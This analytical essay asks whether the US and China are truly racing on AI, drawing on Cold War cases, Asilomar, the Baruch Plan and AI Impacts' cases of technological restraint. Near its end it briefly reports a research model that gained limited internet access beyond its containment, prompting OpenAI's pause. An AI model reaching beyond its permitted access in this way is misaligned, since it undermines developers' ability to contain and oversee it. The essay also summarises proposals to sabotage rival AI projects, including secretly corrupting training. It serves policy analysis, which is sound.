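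A commenter named Stefan objected that Belfield built his lessons on two cases that fit and mentioned the contrary ones only in passing. Belfield agreed that his essay could not establish a general pattern, because he had not defined which races to count, had arguably picked cases by their outcome, and had relied mainly on two books. He said he wanted to give readers, especially machine-learning researchers who know little history, a memorable example of what can happen. He suspects that overestimating a rival is more common than underestimating one, because fear makes people cautious and defence industries profit from alarming figures, but he would like someone to check. Until someone does, history supports the advice to find out whether a rival is really racing, but we can't use it to estimate the odds that it is.

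Another commenter, Christian, thought the essay relied on hindsight. He argued that if a government cannot tell whether a murderous regime is about to get a decisive weapon, it should weigh the possible outcomes instead of defaulting to scepticism. Belfield accepted that the early decisions, in 1939–42 and 1957–59, were defensible.

The earlier worked example shows roughly how to weigh this. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster if either side hurries. Hurrying gains 28 points if the rival is also hurrying (12 instead of −16) and loses 20 if the rival is going slowly (40 instead of 60). It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is hurrying exceeds 20/48, or about 42 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A government should therefore demand more evidence of a rival when the technology is more dangerous. The calculation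 treats the rival's choice as fixed, but in a security dilemma, one side's hurrying makes the other more likely to hurry, which raises the threshold further.

### Is the United States racing China?

Many people in Washington assume that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies and their advisers spread this idea. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending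 three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

People with money at stake can still be right, so the evidence from China matters more. China's main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also finds no concerted government effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is less lopsided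 for Alibaba, which plans to spend more than $53 billion.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They also say the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Their support is only partly independent, because they rely on work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article.

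Chinese companies are serious competitors, though. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model called R1, and David Sacks, then the White House's top AI adviser, said it showed that the race was "very competitive". Transformer reports that he also used R1 to defend President Trump's decision to scrap the previous government's order on AI, so he too was promoting a policy. But anyone could download R1 and test it, whereas most of the Soviet missiles in the missile gap existed only in estimates.

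A good model shows what Chinese companies can do, but not what the Chinese government is trying to do. Belfield suggests watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where the computing power is, and what the government spends. China does not seem to be running a secret sprint by the first of these signs, because its leading companies give away their best-known models. But they may be doing so to win users while they are behind, and they could stop.

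Checking whether a rival is really racing will be harder with AI than it was with bombers in the 1950s. A spy plane could photograph bombers, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is difficult to count, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. On present evidence, American companies have real Chinese competitors, but there is little sign that the Chinese state is sprinting to superintelligence. An American Manhattan Project for AI would therefore begin as a mistaken race, though it might soon prompt China to join. After the White House published a plan in 2025 that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China.

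### How long leads last

Even when a rival is real, hurrying makes sense only if finishing first brings some benefit. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, a little over four years. Some people consider this the clearest modern case of a decisive lead. Brow argues that the monopoly let the United States send soldiers home while still facing a much larger Soviet army, and gave it the confidence to stay in Europe and resist when the Soviets cut off Berlin in 1948. Some senior officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb, but the government rejected the idea.

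Sceptics doubt that such an attack would have worked. The United States had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948, most of them about as powerful as those it had dropped on Japan, and its slow bombers would have had to get past new jet fighters. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb. It seems to have helped the United States keep what it had, but not dictate to its rival. That limit may not apply to AI. The Americans needed years to turn one working bomb into a large arsenal, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model at once and run as many copies as its chips allow.

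Brow compares the atomic monopoly with two other military leads:

| Technology | Leader | Length of lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain over Germany | About nine months in 1940 | Germany built its own effective warning system |
| Atomic weapons | United States over the Soviet Union | Just over four years | The Soviet test of 1949 |
| Stealth aircraft | United States over all others | About twenty years, to 2002 | New Chinese and Russian defences |

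Germany had the better radar sets, but Britain gained its advantage by connecting radar stations, fighters and commanders in one system whose single purpose was to stop air raids. Brow concludes that fitting a technology into a strategy matters more than keeping it secret, and that a lead lasts only until a capable rival matches or counters it.

Brow's figures are rough. The nine months are longer than the Battle of Britain, and he defines the American nuclear advantage as ending in 1949, although the United States still had 3,127 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 354 in 1960. The twenty years of stealth are even less informative about races between equals, because the Americans designed stealth aircraft to beat Soviet air defences but used them against much weaker countries such as Iraq and Serbia. Nobody knows how much the lead would have helped against the Soviet Union. Against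 a capable rival that was trying to catch up, the leads he describes lasted months or a few years.

In the space race, the prize was mostly prestige. Sputnik gave the Soviet Union a propaganda victory, but American security officials did not think it had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Both countries had announced plans to launch a satellite, and according to CSIS, the United States could have done so a year earlier if Eisenhower had made it a priority. He had preferred to spend the money on missiles. His opponents used Sputnik to attack his thrift, and Congress then passed education and research programmes that officials had already drafted. The Soviet Union's success thus led the United States to spend much more on science. A country that races for prestige may gain it, but its value depends on how much the audience cares, which is hard to predict and which Eisenhower badly misjudged.

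### Inventing first or spreading widely

Military leads may be a poor guide to a general-purpose technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading such a technology through the whole economy helps a country overtake its rivals much more than inventing it first does. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review the book in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

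Ding draws on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because its many mechanical and civil engineers, who were in contact with scientists and entrepreneurs, could spread machinery from trade to trade. In the second, Germany had the top chemists, but the United States rose fastest by using machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding thinks this is because computers spread more widely through the American economy. He also thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has a broader base of people with the skills to apply it.

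The reviewers find Ding's history persuasive but doubt how much it can guide policy. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that the benefits arrive so slowly that a country may have won or lost decades before anyone notices. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions help a technology spread, instead of inferring them from the countries where it spread. They also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If so, a shortage of skilled people would hold a country back less than it did with electricity.

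Transformer cites the AI+ Initiative, China's national plan to put AI into every industry, as evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI. Ding would recommend exactly such a plan to a country that wanted to overtake the United States. China may therefore be competing hard to spread AI through its economy, the contest he thinks decides the outcome, while Washington watches for a race to AGI. Competing to spread AI gives neither side much reason to skimp on safety to launch a model a few months sooner.

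Scott Alexander goes further in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but left the balance of power much the same, and every developed country now has all three. He thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. In his view, a country that is two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, much as a country without the best stealth bomber has slightly worse planes. Ding's history suggests that Alexander understates how far such technologies can shift power between countries, but they agree that the inventor's head start doesn't cause the shift.

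Alexander makes an exception for an AI that could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead turned overnight into thousands of years of progress. Coming first would then matter enormously. He was sceptical that this would happen, but his main complaint is that people argue inconsistently. They say that safety can wait because AI is an ordinary technology, and also that it must wait because the race is too important to lose. But there is only a race to lose if AI is extraordinary, in which case it is also powerful enough to be very dangerous.

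### Could superintelligence be decisive?

Rendall and colleagues take the exception seriously, arguing that AI could speed up its own development so much that one state would have superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, before its rivals could respond. They say AI's growing role in writing AI software may be an early stage of this. Some analysts they cite fear that such a state could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. Either would remove the threat of retaliation that has limited the value of every nuclear lead since 1949.

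Others doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and some analysts expect spies to make any lead brief, as Soviet spies helped to do in the 1940s. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues fairly reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Past leads were short-lived, but none was in a technology that could invent its own successor, so they are only weak evidence about one that can.

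The three think the prize could be decisive, but they oppose racing for it because the United States might lose. A rival that saw a decisive lead coming might also risk war to prevent it, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. They admit that a preventive war is hard to imagine while leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, but they think that could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

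Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the main opposing argument in 2024, writing that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on China not attacking first and on an American government that would slow down, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about the problem. The plan also requires a long lead. If the lead were only three months, a pause of that length would use it up. If takeoff were so fast that a three-month lead was decisive, the leader would have only those three months to make the system safe.

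## When have people held back from a valuable technology?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases of technological restraint, in which someone slows or gives up a technology they had reason to want. A case counts only if the person or organisation expected large gains and held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others, so a company that drops a product because it costs too much doesn't count. Such cases are exceptions to an assumption often made by people who say nobody can slow AI down, which is that governments and companies never turn down a technology worth a great deal to them.

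Jeffrey Heninger researched three cases, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates of what was at stake:

| Technology | Value given up | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition to experiments from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Protests, political decisions and costly regulation |
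| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards |

### Three technologies people resisted

One kind of geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. In the geoengineering instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger puts its direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Until 2006, climate scientists treated even writing about it as taboo, and one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year.

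Between 2010 and Heninger's study, researchers tried twice to test geoengineering outdoors, but neither test took place. Most climate scientists opposed it, public funders tended to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal. Governments were then unwilling to use the method because nobody had measured its risks.

Countries have differed much more over nuclear power. Heninger's nuclear instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) contrasts France, which gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, with Italy, which closed all four of its plants after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The French government had announced its programme without a public or parliamentary debate. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors. By one estimate, closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year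 in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but its regulators kept tightening the rules, sometimes during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year under better rules. That may overstate the incentive to build reactors, because coal supplied only a fifth of the country's electricity by 2022, and he finds that replacing natural gas would save little directly.

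The vaccine case concerns challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines one to eight months sooner, saving about 720,000 years of life for each month gained. The actual number saved would also depend on how soon factories could have made the doses. Researchers in Britain infected the first volunteers about a year after the pandemic began, when regulators had already approved several vaccines. Heninger attributes the delay to the incentives of ethics boards, which get blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved but not if strangers die because they refused one.

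### Would a rival have gained?

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. He thinks a drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might not have survived. Scientists seem to have the most influence while a technology is new, as they did with geoengineering. He also finds that limiting a technology's use can slow its improvement. The cost of nuclear reactors fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, until about 1970, when opposition and regulation left builders with fewer chances to learn.

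His main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted, since it is unclear who could have captured the value. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, at most a hundredth of the estimated benefit to the world. Vaccine makers might have earned little extra by selling two months earlier.

The cases are also weak evidence about races. If one country had cooled the planet, the others would have shared the benefit without paying, although they might have disagreed about the right temperature. Italy gave up cheap nuclear power, but French reactors did not threaten it. Vaccine makers were competing, but the same rules bound all of them, so none could win by ignoring ethics boards. The vaccine case is therefore the most useful of the three for thinking about rival AI companies, at least where one regulator has authority over them all.

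American restraint over nuclear power has weakened since Heninger wrote, partly because of AI. The United States has completed only three reactors this century, according to the energy news site Heatmap, and President Trump has issued orders to simplify licensing. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms that need power for data centres among the main backers of new reactors. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* criticises officials for using a supposed AI arms race with China to justify discarding Cold War safety limits. Looser rules might be an improvement, since Korzekwa considers the existing ones gravely mistaken. But the restraint, which lasted for decades when the benefit at stake was cheaper electricity, looks less secure now that electricity seems necessary for beating a rival.

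Korzekwa sees further difficulties in applying the lessons to AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look like one updating a search engine. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. AI rules as effective as nuclear regulation could therefore still fail.

### The scientists who stopped their own work

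Scientists compete to publish first, so the biologists who held back in the 1970s came closer to showing restraint in a race. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium. A colleague, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg put the experiment on hold. The next year a new technique made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments.

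In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. Most were American scientists, and 16 were journalists (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). They ended the halt and recommended safety rules, including a list of experiments that nobody should attempt yet.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone obeyed the halt, although nobody enforced it and some eminent scientists disagreed. The main American funder of medical research then made the safety rules a condition of its grants. Companies did not have to follow the rules, but they followed them more rigorously than most universities did. Fear contributed to this success. Many scientists wanted to regulate themselves before politicians did it for them, and on the last night of the meeting a law professor alarmed attendees by explaining who might be liable if someone got hurt.

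Szilárd's campaign to keep fission secret had collapsed after one refusal, but this halt held, probably for two reasons. It lasted only about seven months and covered three types of experiment, which the organisers chose partly because they thought others would accept them. A biologist who ignored it would also have had to publish the results to get any credit, which would have exposed the breach. Neither condition applies to a secret weapons programme. The organisers deliberately left military uses out of the discussion, and the Soviet Union was running its secret biological weapons programme at the time.

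Asilomar is also an incomplete test because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace could not tell whether the scientists would have accepted a long halt if the experiments had looked worse. Several of the scientists later admitted that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about everyone else's. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder now because fields are larger and commercial pressure is stronger. Even so, people still hold up the meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves, as Hurlbut (2025) points out in *Taking responsibility*.

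### The attempt to give up the bomb

Restraint is harder between governments that fear each other. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered, on conditions, to give them up. It proposed international control, which means placing a dangerous technology under an international body instead of national governments. Zaidi and Dafoe trace how the proposal developed and why it failed in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

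In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science, then gradually admit inspectors and exchange information about materials and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had been more hawkish, but he adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. That December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

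In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues made the most detailed proposal in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They believed that inspections alone could not stop a country from turning a civilian programme into a military one. They wanted a new UN authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated so that nobody could make bombs from it. Scientists then wrongly believed such treatment was possible.

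The authority would spread its factories among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would continue its atomic work until the authority existed and then hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June. He told delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters and promised swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. It also required a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked away.

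Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the Security Council veto. Each side was asking the other to give up its best protection first, secrecy for the Soviet Union and the bomb for the United States. Baruch concentrated on opposing the veto, but the veto probably mattered little, because the only real punishment for a great power was war.

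In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. Both sides had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. In February and March 1946 alone, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better terms from Baruch would therefore probably not have saved the plan.

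There is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones, but American officials did seriously consider giving up their monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent war, and scientists who campaigned for control.

### Why a later treaty did better

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was more successful. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs and promised to negotiate on disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The Soviet Union had seen the American proposal of 1946 as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues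 doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

The explanation is plausible, but the treaty also required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan would have. Neither had to surrender its bombs or open its mines, and they kept competing with each other while restraining everyone else. One failure and one success are too few to show how much of the difference came from mutual vulnerability and how much from the easier terms.

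AI may not produce the same kind of balance. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

### Threats, pacing and a short pause

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI rivals are already vulnerable to sabotage by each other. Wang is the Alexandr Wang who warned Congress about Chinese spending. They argue that a state trying to dominate through superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expected this would not try. Rivals could start by spying and secretly corrupting the AI's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and bomb data centres if all else failed.

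They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that everyone had stopped. They also reject an American Manhattan Project, which they think China would attack or otherwise resist. They only briefly mention an international consortium like the one in the Baruch Plan, saying it has attracted less interest from policymakers.

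The historical examples cited offer limited support. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, delayed the programme without ending it.

Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while AI sabotage would have to happen before the rival succeeded. A government would be acting on intelligence about software. That intelligence could be wrong, as it was about the missile gap, and the government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce that risk, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Their strategy might delay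 a race, but it would need some of the same verification that they criticize a moratorium for lacking.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson from 1946, suggesting that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear forces, as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. Those agreements date from the 1970s, when each country could already destroy the other, so they fit the argument that vulnerability came before cooperation.

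In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the Asilomar scientists, who could stop their own experiments, an AI company's employees can't make its competitors stop. The letter shows that many people in the race want a way to slow it, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

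Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require leading AI companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

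Such a law would work like the rules on vaccine trials, because a company that obeyed would not lose ground to American competitors. But a Chinese company three months behind might catch up during a single wait, unless its government imposed a similar rule. Like Baruch's plan, this one has met with suspicion. President Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), accusing the industry of shaping regulation for its own benefit.

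OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. A leading company can therefore interrupt its most important work during a race. But eleven days is a small sacrifice compared with the seven months before Asilomar, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fear a model it could not contain. The pause may not count as resisting temptation by AI Impacts' standard.
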